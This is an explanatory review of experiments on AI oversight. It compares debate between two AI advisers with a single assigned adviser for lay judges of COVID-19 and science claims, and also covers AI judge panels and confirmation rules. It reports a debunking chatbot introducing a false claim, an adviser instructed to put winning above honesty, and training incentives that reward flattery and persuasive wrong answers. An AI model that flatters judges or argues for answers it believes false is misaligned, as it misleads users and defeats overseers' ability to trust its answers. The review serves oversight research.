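In 34 of the conversations about Kirk, including seven with people in the main analysis, the debunking AI wrongly told participants that he had not been murdered. Excluding these conversations did not substantially change the immediate results, but they show that a chatbot assigned to correct rumors about a breaking story can also introduce false claims.

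More people also quit during the debunking conversation than in the other conditions. The difference was especially large in the Trump experiment, where 32 people quit the debunking conversation, three quit the chat about pets and none quit the fact sheet. The researchers assumed that the people who quit had not changed their beliefs. Under harsher assumptions about them, the Kirk results still held, but it became uncertain whether the conversation worked better than the fact sheet after the Trump shooting.

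Evidence that the conversations made people more sceptical of later conspiracy theories is mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, a gunman hid on Trump's property and was later charged with attempted assassination. Among participants who had argued with the AI about the first attempt, the odds of saying that the truth about the second would stay hidden from most people were about half those among the other participants. After the Kirk experiment, the researchers asked about a mass shooting at a Michigan church and found no such effect. Belief in other popular conspiracy theories was 3.3 points lower among those who had talked to the debunking AI, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and was no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for who had returned to answer.

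## Lay judges of disputed COVID-19 claims, with one AI adviser or two opposed

Rahman and colleagues found that people judged disputed COVID-19 claims more accurately after two AI advisers had argued for opposite answers than after one had argued for an assigned answer. The lay judges were 68 Americans, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. A single adviser moved them about as far toward its answer when it was wrong as when it was right. Developers who train AI systems on human approval would therefore reward many wrong answers.

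### Why an opponent might help

In consultancy, the experimenter picks the single adviser's answer at random, so the adviser is wrong about half the time. In debate, the two opposed advisers also rebut each other. In both formats, the judge can ask questions, and the advisers have information the judge lacks.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that an ordinary chatbot user is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The main difference is that the chatbot picks its own answer and is usually right more than half the time.

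In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a way to supervise AI. A misleading adviser can leave out evidence or quietly answer a different question, and a judge without expertise may not notice. An opponent with the same knowledge can point this out. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) explains that this works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie. If it is, debaters do best by making claims that survive rebuttal, and training AI systems to win debates should make them more truthful. But some false claims take one sentence to make and a page of statistics to refute, and if judges lose patience with the refutation, the same training would reward lying.

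One COVID-19 session shows what an opposing adviser could have added. The claim, which the experts had labelled true, was that air conditioning had been shown to carry droplets containing the coronavirus. A skeptical judge began by calling it true with 75% confidence. The single adviser, assigned to argue that it was false, mentioned a study suggesting that air conditioning had helped droplets spread in a restaurant in Guangzhou, China. It then argued that such cases did not make air conditioning a primary route of transmission, although the claim was not about primary routes.

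The judge sensibly asked whether air conditioners recirculate air that can contain the virus. The adviser agreed that they do but said this didn't mean they spread infectious droplets. The judge finished 100% confident that the claim was false. To rebut the adviser, an opposing adviser would only have had to say that the restaurant study was an example of what the claim described.

### Earlier tests with human judges

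The first results were mixed. Quanta Magazine describes a 2022 study in which language models argued for different answers to a difficult multiple-choice test. People who heard the arguments did no better.

Michael and colleagues used human advisers, mostly from New York University's debate team, to stand in for future AI systems that argue well. The judges answered hard questions about science fiction stories they had not read. The advisers had the full text and could show the judge short passages, which the software marked as genuine quotations. Judges were right 84% of the time with two opposed advisers (debate) and 74% with one (consultancy). When GPT-4 replaced the human advisers, the two formats did equally well, perhaps because GPT-4 was not yet good enough at arguing or deceiving.

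The researchers found that in 52% of judges' errors in human consultancy, the adviser had obscured the relevant evidence, which a more skilled adviser would do more effectively. In 46% of the errors in human debate, the honest debater had missed an important argument or piece of evidence, which a more skilled debater would do less often.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found that debate also helped when the advisers were AIs. On similar reading questions, human judges scored 88% with debate, 78% with consultancy (a single adviser) and 60% unaided. Making single advisers more persuasive lowered judges' accuracy, while making debaters more persuasive raised it. If that holds generally, the choice of format will matter more as AI systems get better at arguing.

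These tests used stories the judges hadn't read, so they could not show how judges behave when they already have strong opinions. Rahman and colleagues chose COVID-19 so they could study judges who did.

### The COVID-19 experiment

The researchers surveyed 650 people to find 34 judges with mainstream views and 34 skeptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective. They used 121 claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones, and that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure.

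In each session, a judge called a claim true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then read three rounds of argument from GPT-4o, commenting or asking questions after each, and judged the claim again. Each session took about 11 minutes. The advisers could cite both reliable and unreliable web pages, but judges had to rely on what the advisers wrote about those pages. The single adviser's instructions included the words "winning the game is the primary objective, not absolute honesty".

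| Judges | Format | Sessions | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Debate | 448 | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| All | Consultancy | 448 | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | Debate | 232 | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 227 | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical | Debate | 216 | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Skeptical | Consultancy | 221 | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Mainstream judges' final accuracy was 15.2 percentage points higher after debate than after consultancy. For skeptical judges, the difference was 4.7 points and not statistically significant. Judges started out slightly more accurate in the debate sessions, however. Measured by improvement, debate's advantage was 14.4 points among mainstream judges and 2.0 among skeptics.

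Before hearing any arguments, the two groups were at most about four points apart. A person's opinion of vaccines is evidently a poor guide to whether they can judge a specific claim about antibodies or droplets. The researchers matched claims to topics from the survey, but many of the claims probably didn't involve the issues that divide skeptics from everyone else. The experiment is therefore a weaker test of whether debate can overcome strong convictions than the labels "mainstream" and "skeptical" suggest.

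The published version of the paper also covers claims about climate change. In it, Rahman and colleagues report that debate's advantage was 4 to 10 points across the two topics, which suggests it was smaller for climate than for COVID-19.

### Where debate's advantage came from

The published percentages imply the following numbers of sessions.

| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 283 | 275 |
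| Changed from right to wrong | 43 | 85 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 74 | 79 |
| Right after | 314 | 269 |

Debate had the advantage because judges who began with a right answer abandoned it 15% of the time, compared with 31% in consultancy. Judges who began with a wrong answer switched to the right one about 45% of the time in both formats.

Judges gave up right first answers less often in debate than with a single adviser, but gave up wrong ones just as often. One of the two debaters always backs the judge's first answer, whereas a single adviser opposes it about half the time. That extra support should make judges keep wrong answers more often too, so something else about the debates, or the people judging them, seems to have helped judges tell which answers to keep.

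Some of debate's 10-point advantage over consultancy could come from better judges. The researchers ran all the consultancy sessions first, then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favoring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. These judges also had practice by then and may have learned to expect bad arguments. Their first answers were only slightly more accurate than those in the consultancy sessions, but careful judges would stand out mainly after the arguments began. Comparing the same 51 people across both formats would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

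The number of sessions also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Each judge completed about seven consultancies on average, and those who went on to the debates completed about nine debates, so one unusually gullible person could affect many results. In a statistical model that allowed for repeated sessions, the benefit of debate did not differ significantly between mainstream and skeptical judges. The earlier tests make it plausible that debate helps, but this experiment leaves it uncertain how much it helps, and even more uncertain whom it helps most.

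### Confidence after one adviser and after two

The researchers used the Brier score to measure how well judges' confidence matched their accuracy. If c is a judge's confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

Brier score = average of (c − y)²

Lower scores are better. A judge who is 90% confident scores 0.01 when right and 0.81 when wrong, and one who is always 50% confident scores 0.25. Debate between two opposed advisers improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy, with a single adviser, worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so those judges would have scored better by claiming 50% confidence every time.

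These scores are rough because some judges probably didn't treat the scale as a probability. Someone who thinks a claim is less than 50% likely to be true should call it false, but one judge called a claim true with a confidence of 20. This problem affects both formats, so it probably doesn't explain why the score improved in one and worsened in the other.

Mainstream judges who started wrong and stayed wrong still became about 20 points more confident after consultancy and about 10 points more after debate. Judges in both formats were overconfident, especially those who rated their confidence above 80. In the puzzle experiments, people with a chatbot also became more confident, whether or not its advice was right.

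Judges with little initial confidence benefited most from hearing both sides. Among those whose confidence started at 40 or below, 41% abandoned a right answer after consultancy, compared with 12% after debate. Among those who started above 70, 27% did so after consultancy and 13% after debate. But debate may be less useful for correcting people who are confidently wrong. 33% of them switched to the right answer after debate, compared with 42% after consultancy. That difference was not significant, but it would be expected if these judges listened mainly to the debater who agreed with them.

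### Movement toward right and wrong advice

Rahman and colleagues grouped the consultancy sessions, in which judges had a single adviser, by whether the adviser agreed with the judge's first answer. Regrouping the sessions by whether the adviser was right shows how often judges accepted correct and incorrect advice, which average accuracy does not measure.

| Adviser's answer | Sessions | Judges who agreed before | Judges who agreed after | Movement (points) |
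|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 61.9% | 83.9% | +22.0 |
| Wrong | 230 | 39.1% | 62.6% | +23.5 |

When the adviser was right, for example, judges already agreed with it in 135 sessions and disagreed in 83. Afterwards, they still agreed in 121 of the 135 and had switched to agreeing in 62 of the 83, so they agreed with it in 183 of 218 sessions (83.9%).

Judges ended up accepting right answers more often than wrong ones by 21.3 points, but right answers had already been 22.8 points ahead before the adviser wrote anything. The final lead came from what judges already knew rather than from the exchange.

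Judges look more discerning when only those who initially disagreed with the adviser are counted. Of those who disagreed with a right adviser, 75% switched to its answer, compared with 51% of those who disagreed with a wrong one. Some judges may have noticed that the wrong adviser's arguments were weaker. The difference may also reflect prior knowledge, since judges who disagreed with a wrong adviser had started with the right answer and probably knew more about the claim than those who had started with the wrong one. The published figures can't separate these explanations.

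The near-equal movement also hides a difference between the groups:

| Judges | Movement toward right answers (points) | Movement toward wrong answers (points) | Wrong answers accepted at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | +23.1 | +35.3 | 71.4% |
| Skeptical | +20.9 | +10.8 | 53.2% |

Mainstream judges moved further toward wrong answers than right ones, and skeptics did the reverse. It is hard to explain this by supposing that mainstream judges were more impressed than skeptics when an adviser cited an official body such as the World Health Organization, as the wrong adviser did in the air-conditioning session. Mainstream judges moved only slightly further than skeptics toward right answers, and on that explanation they should have moved much further. Each of these figures comes from about 110 sessions with at most 34 people, so chance could account for much of the pattern.

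Good and bad advice can seem much alike to a judge. In another session, a mainstream judge at first tentatively agreed with the claim that studies had found no benefit from eye protection. The adviser correctly argued that this was false, citing a review in *The Lancet* in which eye protection was associated with a fall in infection risk from 16% to 5.5%. The judge asked how such studies work, got a fluent answer and finished 90% confident that the claim was false. The judge in the air-conditioning session had also asked reasonable questions and received fluent answers with sources, but reached the wrong verdict.

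### What a system could learn from such judges

Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to train a chatbot on human ratings. Developers train a second model to predict the ratings, then adjust the chatbot to earn high scores from that model.

If an answer is given a reward of 1 when the judge accepts it and 0 otherwise, then at the rates above a right answer averages 0.84 and a wrong one 0.63. This favors right answers, but a gap of 21 points is small for a reward meant to train truthfulness. The gap was 40 points in the debates, where the debater with the right answer won 70% of the time and its opponent 30%.

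A system trained on the single adviser's reward could learn to guess. If it has a probability q of being right, its expected reward is

0.63 + 0.21q

Even an answer certain to be wrong scores 0.63. The system would therefore score higher by guessing than by answering "I don't know", unless judges approved of that answer at least 63% of the time.

It could also learn to argue better for wrong answers. Replacing a wrong answer with a right one raises the expected reward by 0.21, while convincing every judge of the wrong answer would raise it by 0.37. On a hard question, the truth may be difficult or impossible to find, and persuasion is then the easier way to improve.

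Flattery could pay as well. The table shows how often judges agreed with the adviser at the end.

| Adviser's answer | Judge already agreed | Judge disagreed at first |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 89.6% | 74.7% |
| Wrong | 81.1% | 50.7% |

Judges approved a wrong answer that matched their first opinion slightly more often than a right answer that contradicted it, though the difference may be due to chance. Matching the judge's opinion still clearly made approval more likely. Because training strengthens whatever tends to come before approval, it could teach a system that can guess a judge's opinion to repeat it back, even without any intention to deceive.

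Being right could gain an AI even less approval on questions that judges know nothing about. If half of the judges started on each side and moved as far as they did here, they would approve right answers 72% of the time and wrong ones about 74%, so accuracy would bring no advantage. If they instead switched at the rates in the table above, the figures would be 82% and 66%, a gap of 16 points, though prior knowledge probably affected those rates too. Scalable oversight is meant for such questions, because people most need help from AI on them.

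Debate may not solve this problem. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites research by Joshua Engels and colleagues, who compared oversight methods in four games. Debate had the highest success rate for a fixed gap in ability between overseer and system, but every method did worse as the system grew stronger.

Rahman and colleagues didn't train GPT-4o on their judges' decisions, so these calculations describe an incentive, not observed behavior. A commenter discussing *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* proposes testing this directly by training an adviser to be as convincing as possible, letting it choose its side, and seeing whether it eventually argues for answers it thinks are wrong.

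### When the adviser picks its own answer

Judges did badly with a single adviser partly because it was wrong in just over half of the sessions. If they still accepted 84% of right answers and 63% of wrong ones from an adviser that was right 90% of the time, the accuracy formula given earlier implies that they would be right 79% of the time, compared with the 70% they achieved with debate. The two formats would be equally accurate if the single adviser were right about 70% of the time.

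Someone who only wants the right answer may therefore do better with one reliable chatbot than with a debate, though they would still accept 63% of its mistakes.

Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argues that researchers should compare debate with an adviser that chooses its own side and learns to argue for it as convincingly as possible. He expects this approach to be more effective than ordinary consultancy, where the adviser's answer is assigned at random, and sometimes more effective than debate, even with AI systems that are scheming against their users. Outperforming ordinary consultancy is therefore an easier test for an oversight method than outperforming an adviser that chooses its own side.

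Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, gave 106 people GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants knew that most but not all of the answers were right; 75% were. After about 20 minutes of online research on each question, participants were right 73–74% of the time, no better than if they had accepted every answer. Half also received GPT-4's suggestions on how to check each answer, but these didn't improve their overall accuracy.

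The research increased people's confidence even in GPT-4's wrong answers, though less than in its right ones. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be correct. Failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence when the searcher doesn't know where to look, and experts judged that only 39% of GPT-4's suggestions would have led a non-expert toward the right answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which an oversight method had beaten a leading model that chose its own answers. They did not test multi-round debates, so their results don't show that debate would fail.

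Assigning an AI a side may also change how well it argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* reports the effect in its title, although raters who compared arguments directly judged those against a model's beliefs to be of higher quality. If GPT-4o had correct beliefs about most of the COVID-19 claims, the advisers assigned the wrong side were usually arguing against their beliefs. A model arguing for an error it believes could be more persuasive, and judges would then accept more than 63% of its errors.

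How much a debate helps the judge also depends on the quality of the opposition. *When does debate help a weak judge?* tested AI judges on code, logic and mathematics, with one model giving an answer and another criticizing it. The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and judges did much worse when the critic was mistaken. In the COVID-19 debates one side was always right, so the judge always heard a case for the truth. Outside an experiment, two similar models may share a misconception, and then neither will challenge it unless instructed to.

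### AI judges and newer advisers

Rahman and colleagues also replaced the human judges with AI. GPT-4o reached 69.8% accuracy after debates, about the same as people. When they gave it the backgrounds and COVID-19 beliefs of real participants, it reached 78.5% if the debaters were also given these profiles and could adapt to them, and 77.3% if they weren't. But the judge and the debaters were the same model, and its training data probably covered many of these claims, so the result doesn't show that an AI judge can supervise a more knowledgeable system. A single wrong adviser also sharply reduced the AI judges' accuracy.

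GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models can probably argue better for either side. The findings of Khan and colleagues suggest that judges would do worse with a newer single adviser and better with newer debaters. The COVID-19 experiment used one model throughout, so it can't test this.

Its judges had also lived through the pandemic and were right more than 60% of the time before they heard any arguments. To see how much the arguments contribute, researchers need questions that judges can't already answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses such questions.

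## Lay judges, alone and in groups, on unfamiliar science

Lay judges answered unfamiliar scientific questions more accurately after hearing two AI advisers argue over them, but they were still wrong about four times in ten. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* reports five experiments that Carro, Mester and colleagues ran with 507 people, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for all the advisers. As with COVID-19 claims, a single adviser assigned to one side did not help. The researchers also tested AI judges and groups of lay judges.

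### The questions

The ten topics included nuclear fusion, mirror-image molecules and lab-grown embryo models. For each, the researchers wrote a true and a false general statement, and ten pairs of specific statements that fitted them. Participants first chose between the two general statements, and the researchers kept roughly equal numbers who chose rightly and wrongly, dropping some at random where necessary. The judges' initial accuracy was therefore around 50% or below, because about half held a general belief that favored the wrong specific answer.

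On the topic of supersonic aircraft, some participants believed that nobody had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. They might then have to choose between two accounts of American policy in the 1970s. In the true account, the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which held back an existing market. In the false one, the government paid for exploratory research and lost interest after deciding that such flights weren't viable. Anyone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed will probably choose the false account.

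In the debate, one adviser pointed out that Concorde began commercial service in 1976 and that an American ban dated from 1973. The other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist. Each adviser had three turns of up to 100 words, and then the judge chose again. Nobody judged more than one session, so judges could not learn from practice to expect bad arguments, as judges in the COVID-19 debates might have.

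The choice of questions could make debate look more effective than it is. In all ten topics, the true general statement was that a technology or discovery exists or is making progress, and the false one denied it. A judge who simply became readier to believe in new technology would therefore count as more accurate. The adviser with the right answer could also cite real machines and dates, which its opponent had to explain away. No outside experts checked the statements, and some are arguable. For example, the American government funded a supersonic airliner until Congress stopped the money in 1971, so the supposedly false account of its policy is partly right.

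### One judge at a time

The numbers below are derived from the published percentages. The last column adds two groups that read the same kind of debate before a discussion.

| | One adviser | Debate | All three groups that read a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80 | 92 | 324 |
| Right before | 41 (51.3%) | 38 (41.3%) | 157 (48.5%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 18 | 4 | 25 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 16 | 19 | 58 |
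| Right after | 39 (48.8%) | 53 (57.6%) | 190 (58.6%) |

The debate group's rise from 41.3% to 57.6% was statistically significant (p = .028, corrected for multiple tests), but the small fall with one adviser was not (p = 1.0). The debate group started unusually low, and low scores tend to rise on a second attempt. This may have inflated the gain, but it can't account for 19 corrections against four new errors. Combining all three groups gives a rise of about 10 points, which is probably a better estimate than 16.

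Judges who started with a wrong answer switched to the right one 35% of the time across the three debate groups and 41% of the time with one adviser, so debate did not correct wrong answers more often, despite the paper's title. Judges who started with the right answer abandoned it less often after debate (16%) than after hearing one adviser (44%). The COVID-19 judges showed the same pattern, abandoning right answers 15% of the time after debate and 31% of the time after hearing one adviser.

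Judges with the wrong general belief gained most from debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0% to 44.4%, still below the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy among judges with the right general belief rose from 61.7% to 70.2%.

Judges' confidence rose most with one adviser, from 57 to 73 out of 100, although their accuracy did not improve. After debate, confidence rose from 58 to 68. Carro and colleagues found that post-debate judgments with a confidence of 85 or more were 75% accurate, which was higher than for the rest. A developer could train an AI system on only those high-confidence judgments, but would have to discard about 72% of the total.

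In another experiment, 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same topic. After the debate on the supersonic ban, for instance, the new question could be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight, which someone who had just learned about Concorde could work out. Accuracy was 50.6% on the original question before the debate and 58.4% on the new one afterwards, but the 58.4% was not significantly above chance (p = 1.0 after correction).

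The researchers nevertheless suggest that the benefit carries over to a new question, because final accuracy was almost the same as when the question stayed the same. But with so few people, true accuracy on the new question could have been 13 points lower, which would leave no benefit. The experiment therefore neither supports the claim nor rules it out.

An accuracy of 57.6% is far too low for reliable supervision. If developers rewarded the winning adviser, they would reward right answers only 15 percentage points more often than wrong ones, compared with 40 points in the COVID-19 debates.

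Theoretical arguments for debate usually assume that human judges are wrong on only a small fraction of questions. The UK AI Security Institute's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* identifies systematic error as a weak point. Asking more people averages out random mistakes but doesn't help when most people make the same one. In these theories, people usually settle only the small questions left after the debaters have broken a dispute down, which should be easier than judging the whole dispute. The 42% error rate therefore doesn't directly measure the error that the theory has to tolerate. But AI systems trained to win could steer debates toward the small questions that people tend to get wrong.

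### Voting and discussion

Carro and colleagues tested voting by forming 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate. The members never met, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards. In a simple vote, the statement with at least two supporters won. In a weighted vote, each vote counted in proportion to the judge's confidence, a method adapted from *ReConcile* (2023), which used it for panels of AI models. If two judges chose one statement with confidence of 40 and 30, and the third chose the other with 90, the third judge's answer would win 90 to 70.

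The researchers also tested discussion. Two to four people each read a debate and answered alone, then talked in a chat room for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. Each person then answered again, and they did not have to agree. In a mixed version, one person talked with two AI models, each arguing for one of the statements.

| Method | Right before debate | Right after debate | Right after discussion |
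|---|---|---|---|
| Simple vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both kinds of vote gained 19.4 points (p = .028), but much of that gain comes from the arithmetic of voting. If three judges are each right with probability q and make unrelated mistakes, the majority is right with probability

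q² × (3 − 2q)

Voting pushes accuracy further from 50% in whichever direction it already lies. Individuals in these groups improved by 13 points. If their accuracy rose from 45% to 58%, the formula predicts that the accuracy of simple votes would rise from 43% to 62%, which is almost exactly what happened. Voting therefore makes the final result only about four points more accurate than a typical member's own answer.

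Weighting votes by confidence added little. After the debate, the weighted vote was right for 47 groups and the simple vote for 45, the same two-group lead it had before anyone read a debate. Voting often failed when most members of a group had the wrong general belief. In those groups, the weighted vote was right 44.4% of the time after the debate, compared with 86.1% where most members had the right one.

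Discussion among people left accuracy almost unchanged but raised average confidence from 66 to 71. The small gain after discussion with AI models was not significant.

### AI models as judges

The paper's most worrying finding about groups comes from panels of three or seven copies of an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, not people. The researchers instructed some copies to hold the right general belief and the others the wrong one, so that one side had a majority of one. After the debate, the copies exchanged arguments, and those in the minority often switched to the majority's side.

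| Panel | Right minority switched to wrong | Wrong minority switched to right |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of one model | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of one model | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three judges from a mix of models | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven judges from a mix of models | 11.1% | 27.8% |

When all the judges were copies of one model, correct minorities gave way more often than wrong ones. Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive, or that the copies held the implanted false beliefs more firmly. In panels of different models, wrong minorities gave way more often, although the difference between the two kinds of panel was statistically clear only with seven judges. The mixed panels also gave each model a different demographic persona, so the variety of models may not be the cause. The researchers don't report the same comparison for people.

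Requiring identical copies of a model to agree reduced their accuracy from 49.0% after the debate to 44.0%. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) likewise found that AI models in discussion often abandon correct answers in response to other models, even when the stronger models outnumber the weaker ones.

Single AI judges gained less consistently from debate than people did. Most judges without implanted beliefs already knew many of the answers, which left little room to improve. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, the only significant gain. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, not quite a significant drop, and Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

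The order of the arguments accounted for much of Gemma's fall. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the true side came first and 27.3% when it came second. *When does debate help a weak judge?* also reports that debate beats a single adviser only when the AI judge is above a certain level of ability. That could explain Gemma's result but not the fall for Claude Sonnet 4, a much stronger model.

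With implanted beliefs, the AI judges started near 50% accuracy, as people did. Debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50.3% to 60.1% but left Claude Sonnet 4's about the same. Claude judges with the right belief became slightly more accurate, and those with the wrong belief became slightly less accurate. The judges' instructions were to answer from the assigned belief but revise it if the arguments were strong enough. The results therefore partly reflect how each model resolved that conflict, and they are poor evidence that an AI model can stand in for a person who is honestly mistaken.

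### Collecting judgments before anyone sees the AI's answer

Voting kept the judges' answers separate. Berger and colleagues apply the same idea to people and AI. A person answers a question without seeing the AI's answer. If the two agree, their answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, decides.

The researchers tested this rule by recombining answers from ten existing datasets, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake hotel reviews. In all ten, the rule was more accurate than showing people the AI's advice, by 0.2 to 6.6 points. However, nobody worked under the rule, and people might take less care if they knew others would check their answers. The rule also needs a second person in 20–49% of cases, so some of its advantage may come from the extra person.

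One of the datasets was the experiment in which ChatGPT checked 40 political headlines. Here the rule was 3.0 points more accurate than showing people ChatGPT's checks, but the 95% interval runs from a loss of 4.2 points to a gain of 9.9. The rule needed a second person in 48% of cases, partly because Berger and colleagues counted ChatGPT's unsure replies as wrong answers, which made ChatGPT right only 52% of the time. In practice, an unsure reply could go to a second person without counting as a vote. The reanalysis is therefore weak evidence about headlines, and it can't show how the rule would work with a better chatbot.

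Suppose a chatbot is right about 80 of 100 claims, a person working alone is right about 70, and their mistakes are unrelated.

| | Person and chatbot agree | Person and chatbot disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Person answers alone | 62 claims: both right on 56, both wrong on 6 | 38 claims: chatbot right on 24, person right on 14 |
| Person adopts the chatbot's answer | 100 claims: both right on 80, both wrong on 20 | None |

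When the person answers alone, an answer that matches the chatbot's is 90% likely to be right. The 38 disagreements include 14 of the chatbot's 20 errors, so the disagreements are the claims to check. If the person defers to the chatbot, what they knew about those 14 claims goes unrecorded. Their agreement then adds no information, and nobody can tell which claims to check.

If h is a person's accuracy and p is the AI's, and mistakes are unrelated, the accuracy of the rule is

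hp + h²(1 − p) + h(1 − h)p

The terms cover the cases where the first person and the AI are both right, where the first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person agrees with the first, and where the AI is right, the first person is wrong and the second person agrees with the AI. In the example, they add up to 0.56 + 0.098 + 0.168, or about 83%, which is slightly better than the AI alone.

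Deference also makes large groups less useful. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) describes AI as a single authoritative source that many people consult privately. If 11 people are each right 70% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority is right 92% of the time. If all 11 instead adopt the answers of a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, their majority is also right 80% of the time, no more often than one person using the chatbot.

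Group members' mistakes overlap even when they don't defer to one another, so grouping helps less than it would if their mistakes were independent. In *Wisdom from Diversity* (2025), simple averages of AI models' judgments stopped improving beyond four models. Mixed groups of people and AI beat both human-only and AI-only groups, but only when the researchers selected or weighted the members. With simple averaging, mixed groups scored between the other two. Letting people weigh the opinions themselves may not help either. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) notes that people prefer to choose among opinions but rarely do better than a simple average.

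### More accurate, but worse at catching the AI's errors

Across the ten datasets, the gains came from cases where the AI was right. When the AI was right and the first person disagreed, the second person supported the AI 71% of the time, whereas people who saw correct advice adopted it 34% of the time. But when the AI was wrong and the first person was right, the second person overruled the AI only 47% of the time, whereas people who saw the wrong advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. People and AI systems seem to find some of the same cases hard, so a second person often makes the AI's mistake independently.

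When the AI was wrong, the rule was therefore about 12 points less accurate than people with advice and 17 points less accurate than people working alone. It was still more accurate overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. That makes it a poor choice for a supervisor whose job is to find the AI's errors. The disagreements are still useful if someone with more knowledge examines them, and Berger and colleagues suggest using experts as the second person.

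The rule may also be less accurate than the AI alone, as it was on all six datasets on which Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested it in *The hybrid confirmation tree*. It still beat a majority vote of three people by 2 to 10 points, with 28–44% fewer human judgments.

Independent judgments add least when people know almost nothing about a question. In a task where people spotted fake hotel reviews only 51% of the time, AI advice with extra information, such as the AI's accuracy, sometimes beat the rule. People in the unfamiliar-science experiments were also close to 50% before they read a debate. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the formula gives them an accuracy of 70%, or 78% if a debate first raises their own accuracy to about 59%. They would be right 90% of the time if they accepted every answer from that AI.
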